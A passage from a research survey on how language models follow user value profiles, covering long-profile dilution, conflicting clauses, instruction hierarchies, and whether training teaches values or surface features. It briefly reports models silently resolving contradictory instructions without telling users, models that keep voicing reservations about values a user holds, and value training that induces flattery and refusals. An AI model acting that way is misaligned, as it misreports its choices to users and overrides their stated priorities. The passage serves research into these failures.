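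A smaller experiment tested whether models make this kind of adjustment. It paired a country, the United States or India, with a preference about risk, planning or social life that was either relevant to the question or not. A relevant preference should reduce the need to guess from nationality. In the trained version of Qwen2.5, the country had about half as much effect when the preference was relevant as when it was unrelated, while in the base model the two effects were nearly equal. Training changed Tülu 3 and Qwen3 in the same direction but Qwen3.5 in the opposite one, and the results for OLMo-3 and Llama 3.1 were unclear. Unrelated preferences also affected the models' choices.

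### All 19 values or only the relevant ones

If a long profile weakens the effect of each value, one remedy is to give the model only the part relevant to the request. Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared this with giving the model all 19 Schwartz values, using 152 profiles of real survey respondents. The requests were invented dilemmas in which two values conflict. In one, the user is deciding whether to accept a six-month residency that would mean long stretches away from their neighbours and their sister, who has newborn twins, when all of them depend on the user.

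The full-profile prompt sorts all 19 values into the five priority bands and defines each one. The targeted prompt depends on the request. A language model first rates each value's relevance to the dilemma, r, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then multiplies this by the user's own score for the value, u, which is positive if the value matters more to the user than their average value does, and negative if it matters less:

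s = u × r

The prompt includes the two values with the highest s. It also names up to two relevant values with negative scores and tells the model to give them lower priority. For Ana's job offer, the calculation might look like this:

| Value | Ana's score, u | Relevance, r | s | In the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | High priority |
| Tolerance | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Self-direction | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | High priority |
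| Wealth | −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 | Lower priority |

Tolerance matters more to Ana than self-direction, but it has no bearing on the job and drops out.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh scored the responses by the rank correlation between GPT-4o-mini's value ratings and the user's own priorities, counting only the values relevant to the dilemma:

| Model | No information about the user | Demographics | Full profile | Relevant values |
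|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.131 | 0.133 | 0.292 | 0.372 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.096 | 0.083 | 0.399 | 0.541 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.214 | 0.354 |

The full profile helps all three models, so its values have some effect. But the shorter, targeted prompt helps more, even though it contains less information about the user. The full profile also makes Qwen3's advice less logical, according to a GPT-4o judge, which rated its logic 2.90 out of 5, compared with 3.49 for the targeted prompt and 4.07 with no information about the user.

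The targeted prompt helped some users much more than others. It raised Qwen3's correlation from 0.17 to 0.45 for users whose top value was dominance, but only from 0.52 to 0.61 for those who put concern for all people first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that models express caring, cautious values more easily because these match their default behaviour. Users with less typical priorities may therefore lose more when those priorities are one part of a long list.

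It is less clear that leaving out irrelevant values produces the gain. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed the lower-priority values from the targeted prompt for Llama, the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, almost the same as with the full profile. The full profile also marks some values as low priority, but it has no instruction to put specific values above others. Adding that instruction to it would show how much of the advantage comes from leaving out irrelevant values.

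The scoring also somewhat favours the targeted prompt, because the same relevance ratings determine which values go into the prompt and which count towards the score. Human readers judged responses from the targeted prompt and the unpersonalized model, but not the full-profile responses. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the presence of the selected values at 4.62 with the targeted prompt and 4.44 with the unpersonalized model, a small but real difference.

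Still, the result fits with the tests by Okite and colleagues, where irrelevant preferences did harm. A developer with long profiles can reasonably try selecting the relevant values before each request. The risk is mistakenly leaving out a value that could still have had some influence in the full profile.

### What this implies for profile-trained models

The models that Zhou and colleagues tested were trained as general assistants, which did not specifically reward them for treating two wordings of a value alike or for finding the relevant line in a long profile. Profile training could reward both. The best sign that it can help is that CoSAlign scored well on the five long, handwritten safety configs after training only on templated ones. However, that test involved permissions, and it compared methods instead of measuring how much of its effect each clause kept.

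Profile-trained models do usually start from open models of the same kind and size, including Llama 3.1 8B itself, so their training has to overcome the same dilution. Good results on profiles of three clauses therefore don't show that a model will follow a profile of thirty.

The stage of training may also matter. In the three model families where Zhou and colleagues could examine each stage, SFT changed the relative strength of the attributes, while DPO came much closer to scaling them all by the same factor. If profile training behaves similarly, SFT would do more to determine which values a model responds to, and DPO would mostly adjust how strongly it responds. But DPO on value profiles, unlike ordinary DPO, gives the model direct comparisons between answers for different users, so its effect could well be less uniform.

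The exact figures are unlikely to carry over from one model to another. When Zhou and colleagues used one model's effects to predict another's, the median Q² was only 0.47, even after rescaling. Predictions from a model's own base version scored between 0.62 and 0.79. A developer would therefore learn more from comparing a profile-trained model with its own base than from using measurements of a different model.

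Training a model on values and selecting the relevant ones for its prompt can work better together than separately. On Llama, the add-ons that Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained for individual values reached a correlation of 0.377 alone, the targeted prompt reached 0.372 alone, and the two together reached 0.522. The system had already chosen the relevant values, so this result doesn't show whether training can teach a model to choose them from a full profile.

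### Responding to a profile and representing a person

A large effect can be in the wrong direction, so Zhou and colleagues compared models with American survey respondents, grouped by religious attendance, marital status, volunteering and whether they live in a metropolitan area. A typical comparison would be whether people who often attend religious services agree with a statement more than people who rarely do.

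One half of the respondents showed 141 clear differences between groups, and 95% of these had the same direction in the other half. The trained models got the direction right for only 57% to 70% of the differences, compared with 50% for guessing. The results for OLMo-3, Tülu 3 and Qwen3.5 were not reliably better than guessing. Base models did about as well, at 54% to 70%, and assistant training clearly improved the result only for Llama 3.1.

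Training made the models more responsive. Qwen3's answers differed about twice as much between groups of different age and sex after training as before. The trained version was more responsive in all eight comparisons but matched the survey answers worse in six of them, though some other effect of training could be responsible. Much of the problem was overconfidence, because adjusting each model's confidence by a single number removed nearly all of the difference between versions. That adjustment can't correct a model that swaps two groups' answers.

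Value profiles should have an advantage here because a profile like Ana's states her priorities directly, while marital status is weak evidence of what someone thinks. The decoder that Sorensen and colleagues trained on real people's ratings predicted new respondents' answers better with a value profile than without one. The models in the survey comparison had no such training.

But a model may still stereotype a person whose values are stated directly. If told that family security comes first for Ana, it might advise her not to move because it associates that value with cautious people. Ana would have wanted to know how to make the move safe for her children. The advice would differ from Ben's, and it would pass a swapped-profile check if the judge made the same association. Only Ana, or people who share her priorities, could show that it was wrong for her.

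## What does a model do when parts of a profile conflict?

A model may be unable to satisfy every clause of a profile, even if it gives each one its due weight. Some clauses contradict each other as written. For example, no answer can be brief and also explain every step of a long proof. Other clauses conflict only on particular requests. If a profile asks for honesty and kindness, the model can provide both when it explains photosynthesis, but perhaps not when it gives feedback on a clumsy poem that the user plans to read at her father's funeral. A profile can also conflict with the defaults a model acquired in training, as when a user wants criticism without any reassurance but the developer has trained the model to reassure people.

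If two written clauses contradict each other, the user can fix the problem with a single edit, by deleting one or ranking them. Conflicts between honesty and kindness are harder to settle in advance, because she wants both and can't foresee every request that will force a choice. Whether she can change a default depends on the developer, who may have had good reasons for setting it.

### Why there may be no single correct answer

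If the profile gives an order of priority, the model can serve the higher value first. Without one, it can weigh the values for the case at hand, look for a compromise, or ask the user. These approaches can lead to different answers. Suppose a grader scores three invented replies to the poet from 0 to 1:

| Reply | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Frank list of faults | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Praise and one small suggestion | 0.5 | 0.9 |
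| Praise for the best lines, then the main fault | 0.75 | 0.7 |

If honesty has weight w and kindness has the rest,

total = w × honesty + (1 − w) × kindness

The frank list is best when w is above 0.67, the praise is best when w is below 0.44, and the mixed reply is best in between. A strict order of priority is equivalent to setting w to 1 or 0, so in this example it rules out the mixed reply. A profile that names both values without weighting or ranking them is consistent with all three replies.

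In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. Three principles apply: be accurate, refer people to experts and reduce anxiety. Depending on how these are ranked, the preferred reply might warn of a possible brain tumour, gently recommend a doctor, or assure the user that nothing is wrong. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) goes further and describes many value conflicts as "philosophically irreducible".

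When a profile doesn't rank its conflicting values, the model's own tendencies determine which one takes priority. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compares twelve leading models on over 300,000 scenarios that force a trade-off between values, and finds systematic differences in which values their responses favor. The scenarios also exposed contradictions in the specifications that developers write for their own models, so users can hardly be expected to write profiles without any. An unranked profile may therefore get different answers from different models, and a judge with only one reference answer could count a defensible reply as a failure.

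A compromise is sometimes easier to write than to produce by adjusting a model's internal states. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a theorem about adding vectors for two traits to those states. If the vectors point in opposing directions, the model can't express both traits fully, however strongly the second is applied. A written answer can praise a poem in one paragraph and criticize it in the next.

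### Noticing a contradiction

Models often recognize a written contradiction when asked about it, but seldom mention it otherwise. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with 100 requests for things like emails, plans and reviews. GPT-4o added requirements about length, style and other matters, then wrote new requirements that contradicted them, and human annotators corrected the results. For example, one instruction asks for an email of exactly five sentences and later for at least ten.

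When models were asked only whether an instruction contained a conflict, the open model DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 score of 91.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3%, compared with about 49% for guessing. F1 penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms. But when the models had to carry out instructions with one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without comment 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet alerted the user most often, but still in only 45% of cases, either by asking for clarification (36%) or by saying how it had resolved the conflict (9%).

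Detecting conflicts therefore isn't the main problem for these models. It may be for smaller ones, since open models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did poorly even when asked directly. Janus and the CoSAlign version of Llama are only at or just above that size.

Conflicts in value profiles are probably harder to detect than those in this test. He and colleagues kept only indisputable conflicts and excluded ambiguous ones, such as "150–200 words" against "brief". Ana's "Keep answers short" is ambiguous in the same way. Conflicts between different types of requirement, such as a phrase and a tone, were also harder to detect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 74.6% on these and 92.7% on conflicts within one type.

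Asking for clarification at every request would soon annoy the user. With a standing profile, the model could instead check for contradictions once, when the user writes it. That would leave only the conflicts that depend on the request.

### Following a stated order of priority

An order of priority helps only if the model follows it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides this task into three steps: identify the relevant instructions, work out which ones a higher-priority instruction overrides, and write a response that follows the rest. A model can fail at any step. For example, it might correctly rank honesty above kindness and still write a reply that hides the poem's main fault.

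Most tests concern the *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks instructions by their source, usually with the developer's system message above the user's request. In *Control Illusion* (2025), most of six models obeyed the higher-ranked of two conflicting constraints only 9.6% to 45.8% of the time on average. Even with the priority stated explicitly, the best average on simple instructions was GPT-4o's 63.8%. *IHEval* (2025) reports no noticeable improvement from stating the priority rule explicitly. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in these tests.

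A newer benchmark, from *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), is closer to a value profile because its conflicting instructions are all in one message. The researchers number the instructions and tell the model to follow the lower-numbered one when two conflict. They assign the numbers at random, so the model can't rely on an order it learned in training. The 853 tasks involve coding styles and the instructions of 46 real AI agents, with up to 12 levels of priority. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of thirteen models, passing 42.7% of the tasks. Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters passed 6.6%.

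These figures understate how well the models handle individual conflicts, because a model passes a task only if it follows every winning instruction. Tasks average 6 such instructions in the coding set and about 13 in the other. If a model followed each instruction independently with the same probability, a 42.7% pass rate would imply a probability of 0.427^(1/6) = 0.87 with 6 instructions, or 0.94 with 13.

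Conflict itself still clearly lowers accuracy. In one experiment, Zhang, Li and colleagues held the number of winning instructions fixed while they raised the number of levels from 6, with no conflicts, to 12, with up to 11 conflicts. The drop in accuracy ranged from 6.8 points for Qwen3.5-9B to 24.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the coding tasks rose from 15.5% with no reasoning before the answer to 60.9% with high reasoning effort. But it fell by 8.4 points when scores replaced ranks as the notation for priority, even though the order was the same. The way a profile expresses its priorities could therefore matter as much as the wording of its values.

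These tests also treat priority more strictly than most users would. The model must disregard a lower-priority instruction, such as one to use single quotation marks, when it conflicts with a higher-priority one, but a lower-priority value should usually still influence the response. For example, Ana may rank her family's security above her independence and still not want to be told what to do.

### Values that recommend different actions

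A conflict between values is often a choice between two reasonable actions. ConflictScope, an evaluation pipeline, generates such choices and checks how models rank values. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes each scenario in four parts, (d, A, v₁, v₂), where d is the situation, A contains two possible actions, and v₁ and v₂ are values that support different actions. When Ana asks whether to put the family's savings into her own business, v₁ is self-direction and v₂ is security.

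A language model rates how far the tested model's action supports each value. Averaging these ratings over all the scenarios that involve a value gives an alignment score between 0 and 1. If an intervention raises this score from a to a′, then

steerability = (a′ − a) / (1 − a)

When an intervention raises a measurement, its score is the rise divided by the largest rise possible. A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 scores 0.25, and a rise from 0.9 to 1 scores 1. The same formula has no useful lower limit for falls, since a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 would score −4. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues therefore divide a fall by the starting level, which keeps the score at or above −1. They use the score to measure how training on one value affects others.

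*Mind the Gap* by Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) reports findings from the original ConflictScope experiments. When models could respond freely instead of choosing between two options, they shifted from "protective" values towards "personal" ones. A ranking based on multiple-choice questions may therefore not match the advice a model writes. Instructions in the system prompt improved alignment by about 23% for a set of three values, but only about 4% for a set of six.

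Mahajan and colleagues asked 24 models to compare 16 values in pairs. They then put each model's resulting ranking into its system prompt and tested whether its choices in 3,000 dilemmas came closer to that ranking. A few small models improved modestly, but many others got worse, and the Claude models consistently got worse.

This is discouraging for profiles with long rankings, although a profile-trained model faces a slightly different test. Each ranking came from the model itself, so the prompt had less to change. Llama 3.1 405B's ranking and choices, for instance, already correlated at about 0.7. A ranking that differs from the model's own would show more clearly whether the prompt has any influence. The profiles in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiment did differ, and sorting 19 values into priority bands moved the advice somewhat towards the user's priorities.

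### One value at a time

Models respond much more reliably when the prompt favours one of the conflicting values. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It used three scenarios for each of twelve pairs of opposed values from Schwartz's older list of ten. In one scenario, a rival collapses as an athlete is about to break a world record, and the athlete must choose between going on (achievement) and stopping to help (benevolence).

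Each model answered without a role, then as a stakeholder on one side, then as a stakeholder on the other. GPT-4o rated from 1 to 6 how much each response resembled one from a person guided by the value in question. In 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the rating was highest for the stakeholder who favours the value, lower with no role, and lowest for the stakeholder who opposes it. Of the other seven, four were ties and three were small reversals. The two stakeholders' ratings differed by 2.46 points on average, with the smallest difference for security (1.58) and the largest for power (3.20).

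The roles make this result less surprising. One of the athletes is "focused on legacy and records", and the other puts compassion above victory. The prompt therefore already contains the resolution, and the model only has to argue for it. Playing a person who holds a certain value is also a different task from advising that person.

The researchers also explicitly instructed GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone governed by "a single supreme principle", and then gave the value and its definition. The chosen value became the model's top priority in all 20 cases. Two were already first without the instruction, but hedonism rose from tenth to first in GPT-5.2, and so did power in Qwen3-Max.

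Zhang, Xiao and colleagues limit their conclusion to non-adversarial settings and note that isolated conflicts between two values leave out the many-sided trade-offs of real use. Making one principle supreme also removes the difficulty of a profile like Ana's, in which several values matter and none is supposed to govern everything. The experiment shows that a model can put any one of the ten values first, but not that it can keep four of them in the right proportion.

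Results from studies with one supreme value, three values, six values and sixteen values suggest that models follow instructions less closely as more values compete. The studies used different models and measures, so this trend is tentative. A direct test would add clauses to one profile, one at a time, and measure how well the same model follows the stated order of priority.

### When the profile conflicts with a trained default

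Some defaults are meant for users to change. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, assigns rules to five levels of authority. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) includes a prompt that explains the levels. No one can override a "root" rule in a conversation. A "user" rule is a default that the user can override explicitly, and even the user's history or other context can override a "guideline". Such a scheme would presumably allow a preference for criticism without reassurance, but not a request for dangerous help.

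A profile's authority also depends on where it is placed, because instructions in the system message outrank those in the user's message. This ranking can work against the user. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a hierarchy that puts each user's stored configuration above that user's current message. If Ana's profile were stored there, "Keep answers short" would override her request today for a full explanation, even though the request is better evidence of what she wants now.

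A hierarchy of sources also gives no sensible way to settle a conflict between two clauses of one profile, because both have the same authority. The usual tie-break is to follow the later instruction, but then Ana's answers would depend on the order she happened to write her clauses in.

A default can also persist where the user is allowed to change it. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues asked models to discuss the benefits of power and conformity, the models' average attitude stayed slightly negative, at −0.06 and −0.11 on a scale from −2 to 2. The average stayed positive when they asked for the downsides of self-direction and universalism, and no model scored below zero. So a user who values status most might get advice that serves this value but keeps expressing reservations about it.

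In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) report that training can help a model follow a profile instead of a stereotype. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer survey questions as particular Americans, including people with views unusual for their background. On people absent from training, average accuracy rose from 27–29% to 38–41%. On politics, Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 13.8% to 48.4%, which the researchers attribute to atypical traits overriding the stereotype.

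The political scores also fit a simpler explanation, that the models gave nearly everyone the same answers and training only changed which answers they gave. This would make the same scores recur. All three models started at exactly 13.8%. With one exchange of context, Llama and Qwen both averaged 30.5% with a standard deviation of 23.6, which is what two runs at 13.8% and 47.2% would produce. Mistral's final score was also 47.2%.

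### Do the training profiles contain conflicts?

Profile training can teach a model to resolve conflicts only if the data include conflicts. Direct contradictions are probably rare in Multifaceted Collection. Each message combines one preference from each of four dimensions, so two clauses seldom address the same quality. GPT-4-Turbo also wrote all four preferences for the same request, so they were probably compatible. Other datasets exclude contradictions by design. A CoSAlign config either permits a risk category or forbids it, and an AlignX profile has only one direction for each dimension.

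Milder tensions must still occur, for example between a concise style and nuanced insights. The training response resolves the tension, but the data includes no explanation of how. The model may learn GPT-4-Turbo's unstated priorities and apply them to users who have different ones.

These are inferences, since no study of these datasets reports how often clauses conflict. In ordinary alignment data, conflict is common. Buyl and colleagues sorted response pairs by whether the relevant principles agree on the better response, disagree, or don't decide the matter. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) summarizes their results as showing that the principles disagree or don't decide the matter in a large portion of the data. Buyl and colleagues also found that annotators often used their discretion arbitrarily.

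The same method would work on Multifaceted Collection, where each request has three responses. A language model could judge which of two responses better fits each clause, and researchers could count how often the better fit differs between clauses from the same message.

If conflicts turn out to be rare in the training data, developers could add them. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes training on requests that are compatible with a system prompt and requests that partly conflict with it. The model has to learn when one instruction overrides another, and still help with whatever doesn't conflict. For values, the data could pair a profile containing honesty and kindness with a request that allows both and with one that forces a choice. Each forced choice should appear once with honesty ranked first and once with kindness ranked first, so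 that the model has to use the stated order to find the right response.

Schwartz's 19 values form 171 pairs, few enough to cover completely or to divide between training and testing. No published experiment appears to have trained a model to follow stated priorities for some pairs and tested it on the others. Such a test should state the priorities in both orders for every held-out pair, to distinguish a model that has learned to use the stated order from one that has only learned which value usually takes priority. Only the first would change its answer when the order is reversed.

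## Does training teach the value or the features that accompanied it?

In training data, a value always appears alongside other features. Suppose that, in a set of profiles, people who put family security first mostly get long, gentle answers, because the model that wrote the data associates that value with that style. A model trained on these examples could learn to weigh the family's interests, or it could just learn to write long, gentle answers. The data would fit either lesson. The two lessons lead to different replies for Ana, a user who puts family security first but wants short answers. A model that learned only the style might send her several gentle paragraphs that ignore her family's interests, such as her children's schooling.

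No published study appears to have directly tested whether profile-trained models learn the value or the features that accompanied it. But one benchmark separates values from surface features in the choices it gives a model, and several experiments from 2026 trained models on a single value or persona and measured what else changed.

### Forty choices with two explanations

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments. By coincidence, these doctors all specialize in family medicine. An assistant that learns from these choices could conclude that the patient wants explanations, or that the patient wants family doctors.

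Their benchmark deliberately creates such coincidences and then removes them. A model first reads 5, 20 or 40 choices that one user made between two AI agents. The chosen agent always combines a value v₁ with a surface feature s₁, and the rejected agent combines v₂ with s₂. For example, the user might always choose an agent that serves universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) in a formal style over one that serves justice in an informal style. The value and the style predict these choices equally well.

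The benchmark then swaps the agents' styles, and the model predicts which agent the user will choose next. One agent is now universalist and informal (v₁, s₂), and the other is justice-oriented and formal (v₂, s₁). In one legal example, the user has always chosen an agent that avoids harm and reports often over one that corrects past errors and reports rarely. The new choice is between an agent that avoids harm and reports rarely and one that corrects past errors and reports often.

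The *Deep Value Generalization Rate* is the share of predictions that follow the value:

rate = (predictions of v₁ with s₂) ÷ (all predictions)

If a model predicts the universalist, informal agent in 3 of 10 such choices, its rate is 0.3. Guessing would give 0.5, and always following the style would give 0.

Ashkinaze and colleagues used eleven values: six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as honesty and avoiding harm, and five values from Schwartz. GPT-4o proposed the surface features, and crowdworkers helped select 20 pairs that seemed shallow, neutral and widely applicable. The agents work in eight areas, including healthcare, finance and education. The test has 12,000 questions, each in its own prompt.

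Crowdworkers also recognized the values in the text of the choices in most trials, given that they knew what to look for. When told which value a user preferred, they picked the agent with that value in 91% of 200 trials. When told the two combinations of value and feature on offer, they matched each to the right agent in 98% of 210 trials.

### The models mostly followed the surface feature

The nine models had an average rate of 0.30, so they followed the surface feature about 70% of the time. Every model's rate was significantly below 0.5. Ashkinaze and colleagues also tried two other prompts on a sample of 1,302 questions. One told the model to follow the user's underlying values instead of shallow preferences, and the other asked it to write a short rationale before answering.

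| Model | Standard prompt | Told to follow underlying values | Rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
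| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Larger models did no better than smaller ones. In five comparisons within a model family, the smaller model had the higher rate three times, and the average difference was only 0.07. Models did worse when they wrote a rationale, apparently because the rationales often mentioned the surface features. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

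The number of examples made almost no difference either, with a rate of 0.31 for the fewest examples and 0.30 for 20 or 40. The choices all fit both explanations, so forty are as ambiguous as five. The benchmark therefore measures which explanation a model favours when the evidence fits both.

A low rate is hard to call a mistake, because someone who has chosen a formal agent forty times may simply like formality. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction, and they describe their perfect coincidences as a worst case. They also didn't give people the main task, so there is no human rate to compare with 0.30. The second column of the table is stronger evidence, because there the instruction makes clear which explanation to use and every model still falls below 0.5.

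The rate also depended on the value. It was 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism, and lowest for honesty and self-improvement. Models were more likely to follow values they rated as distinctive and uncommon, though the analysis only found a correlation. This could be good news for a user like Ana, if a wish to keep up customs stands out more than a wish for honesty.

### Inferring a value and reading it in a profile

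The models did much better when they didn't have to infer the value. Ashkinaze and colleagues gave them the same checks as the crowdworkers, and the models scored 95% when told the user's preferred value and 99% when told both combinations. So they could recognize a named value in an agent's description, but had trouble working out from past choices that the value was what mattered.

This is an argument for written profiles, because Ana's statement that her family's security comes first removes an ambiguity that her past choices might never resolve, however many there were. The argument is weaker when a language model writes the profile, as in Sorensen and colleagues' work, because that model has to infer the values from ratings. If the people whose posts a rater found offensive all swore a lot, the profile might record a dislike of swearing when the rater actually objected to cruelty.

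A more basic limitation of the benchmark is that the models learned about each user from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. A tendency to follow surface features in a prompt may come from earlier training, but it doesn't show what fine-tuning on profiles would teach. Fine-tuning uses far more examples, and the value and the feature rarely coincide in all of them, so the data usually contain some evidence about which one matters. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest testing whether fine-tuning can teach a model to follow the value.

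### Training on one value and testing 66

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on one value at a time and measured how this affected many others.

The 66 values come from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models. They are standards for an assistant's behaviour, such as avoiding unsolicited moralizing, giving honest feedback on creative work, and respecting the user's chosen approach after raising concerns, so they are closer to Ana's request for options than to her concern for her family. Public preference data contained enough examples to train on 49 of the 66.

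The study used four base models: OLMo-3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 8 and 30 billion. Each was trained separately on each of the 49 values by two methods:

- For DPO, the researchers took 4,000 pairs per value from existing preference datasets, choosing pairs in which one response clearly served the value better. They first gave each base model basic assistant training on 19,748 examples that touched on none of the 66 values.
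- For SFT, they had Qwen3.6-27B write 5,000 examples per value while under instructions to put that value above everything else.

This produced 392 models for the main comparison. The test consisted of 11,188 ConflictScope scenarios, and the measure of transfer is the steerability score from the previous section. Here a is a model's alignment score for one value before it trains on another, and a′ is the score afterwards. A rise counts as a share of the largest rise possible, while for a fall

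transfer = (a′ − a) / a

If training a model to avoid moralizing lowers its score for discouraging excessive reliance from 0.6 to 0.3, the transfer is −0.3/0.6 = −0.5, so the model has lost half of its support for that value.

Training worked for the intended values, with average scores of 0.26 to 0.42 across the eight combinations of model and method. But training on one value also changed others considerably. For Qwen3 8B with DPO, the score for the intended value averaged 0.33, while those for other values averaged 0.18 in size, counting both increases and decreases. In the worst case, training on one value reduced support for another by 79%.

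### Why similar descriptions predict so little

Liu and colleagues found almost no relationship between how similar two values' descriptions are and how much training on one value helps with the other. They measured similarity by converting each description to a vector with a standard text-embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together. Across pairs of values, the rank correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.05, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

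Methods that use a base model's internal activations when it applies a value worked much better, and the best of them reached a correlation of 0.45. One method, *persona vectors*, has the model write some responses that support a value and others that oppose it. It then subtracts the average activations for the opposing responses from the average for the supporting ones. The result is a direction that represents the value inside the model.

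The highest possible figure was about 0.89 rather than 1, because each pair of values has one similarity score, while transfer differs by direction. For example, training on honesty might promote transparency more than training on transparency promotes honesty. Even relative to that maximum, 0.45 is moderate. It corresponds to about a fifth of the variation in the ranking (0.45² = 0.20).

The text comparison improved substantially when the researchers applied the embedding model to example responses instead of descriptions. So the weakness comes mainly from what the descriptions contain, and less from the use of text.

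Two descriptions from the study suggest why. One value is to avoid asking unnecessary clarifying questions, and another is to raise concerns and ask necessary clarifying questions before starting a task. The descriptions share a topic and several words, but a model that learned the first would probably ask fewer questions and do worse at the second. A description may also leave out habits that usually accompany the value in the example responses, such as a gentle tone or long caveats.

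### What counts as close to the training data

These results cast doubt on the usual ways of deciding whether a profile is new. The test messages for Janus had already shown that overlap in wording is a poor guide. An embedding model can recognize paraphrases, but on these 66 values it would have been almost useless for predicting which untrained values benefit from training. A developer who holds out the profiles with the least similar descriptions for testing may therefore be holding out ones that training helps anyway. A new profile that looks familiar could also ask for behaviour that training discouraged.

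A better measure of closeness would compare responses, or the model's activations while it writes them. This is practical because Liu and colleagues found that general examples of each value predicted transfer about as well as the actual training pairs did. Researchers could then rely less on people's judgments when ranking unseen values by their closeness to training.

When Liu and colleagues measured the effect on an untrained value, nothing in the prompt asked the model to follow that value. A profile-trained model, however, reads the new value in its profile, so the similarity of that text to a training profile could matter much more than the 0.05 suggests. For example, a model that has learned to give options to people who "like to make their own decisions" may well do the same for someone who "prefers to decide for herself". The study found that text similarity is almost no use as a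 measure of transfer when the prompt doesn't ask for the value, but it did not test the measure on profiles.

### The teaching method mattered more than the model

Different models trained by the same method showed similar patterns of transfer, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.94. The patterns were less similar between a model trained with DPO and one trained with SFT, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.69, even when both started from the same base model.

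The values were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the models learned them. SFT and DPO differed in loss function, starting point and data all at once, so the study can't show which was responsible. The data are a plausible cause, since the SFT examples all came from one model that took a single value to an extreme, while the DPO pairs came from many sources with ordinary disagreements about quality. If so, what a model learns along with "honesty" depends partly on where the honest answers came from. In Janus's training data, GPT-4-Turbo wrote all of them.

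Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B on 64 different sets of six values. They called a set *coherent* if the persona vectors of its values were similar on average. To test each model, they put a reply that violated one of its values into the conversation as if the model had written it, followed by "Tell me more" from the user. Models with more coherent sets were better at returning to their trained values, with a correlation of 0.43. When the researchers calculated coherence from descriptions instead of persona vectors, the correlation was 0.12 and not significant.

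This is the closest the study comes to a profile with several clauses. It suggests that a model holds on to values more firmly when they call for similar behaviour, a similarity that isn't always apparent from their wording. But each model learned one fixed set of values, and the test measured resistance to pressure, not the ability to follow a new set.

Theories of human values have the same problem. Liu and colleagues scored three ways of grouping values by how well they matched the actual patterns of transfer, with higher scores indicating a better match. Groups based on persona vectors scored 2.61, categories that draw on theories of human values, including Schwartz's, scored 1.62, and groups based on descriptions scored 0.95. Schwartz's circle describes which values go together in people, but a model's training can link them differently.

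### What else comes with a value

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) studied side effects that no list of values would include, such as flattery and refusals. They used DPO to train eight versions of OLMo-2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo (8 to 13 billion parameters) on 15 values, one at a time. Most of the values were desirable, such as empathy, honesty and creativity, but the set also included deception and violence for comparison.

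The training pairs came from four public preference datasets. A small Mistral model listed the values in each response, and a pair qualified if the target value appeared in only one of the two. That response became the preferred one, even if the original dataset had rejected it. The number of pairs ranged from 66,509 for empathy to 637 for violence. Human annotators found the target value in about 77% of the responses they checked, but in only 38% of those for empathy, possibly because people expect empathy from every chatbot and don't notice it.

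The table shows how often the models expressed the target value in their responses to 6,360 prompts on political issues, averaged over the 15 values. In two conditions, the system message told the model to express the value.

| Model | Neither | System message only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| OLMo-2 base | 1.9% | 1.6% | 5.4% | 18.7% |
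| Mistral Nemo base | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
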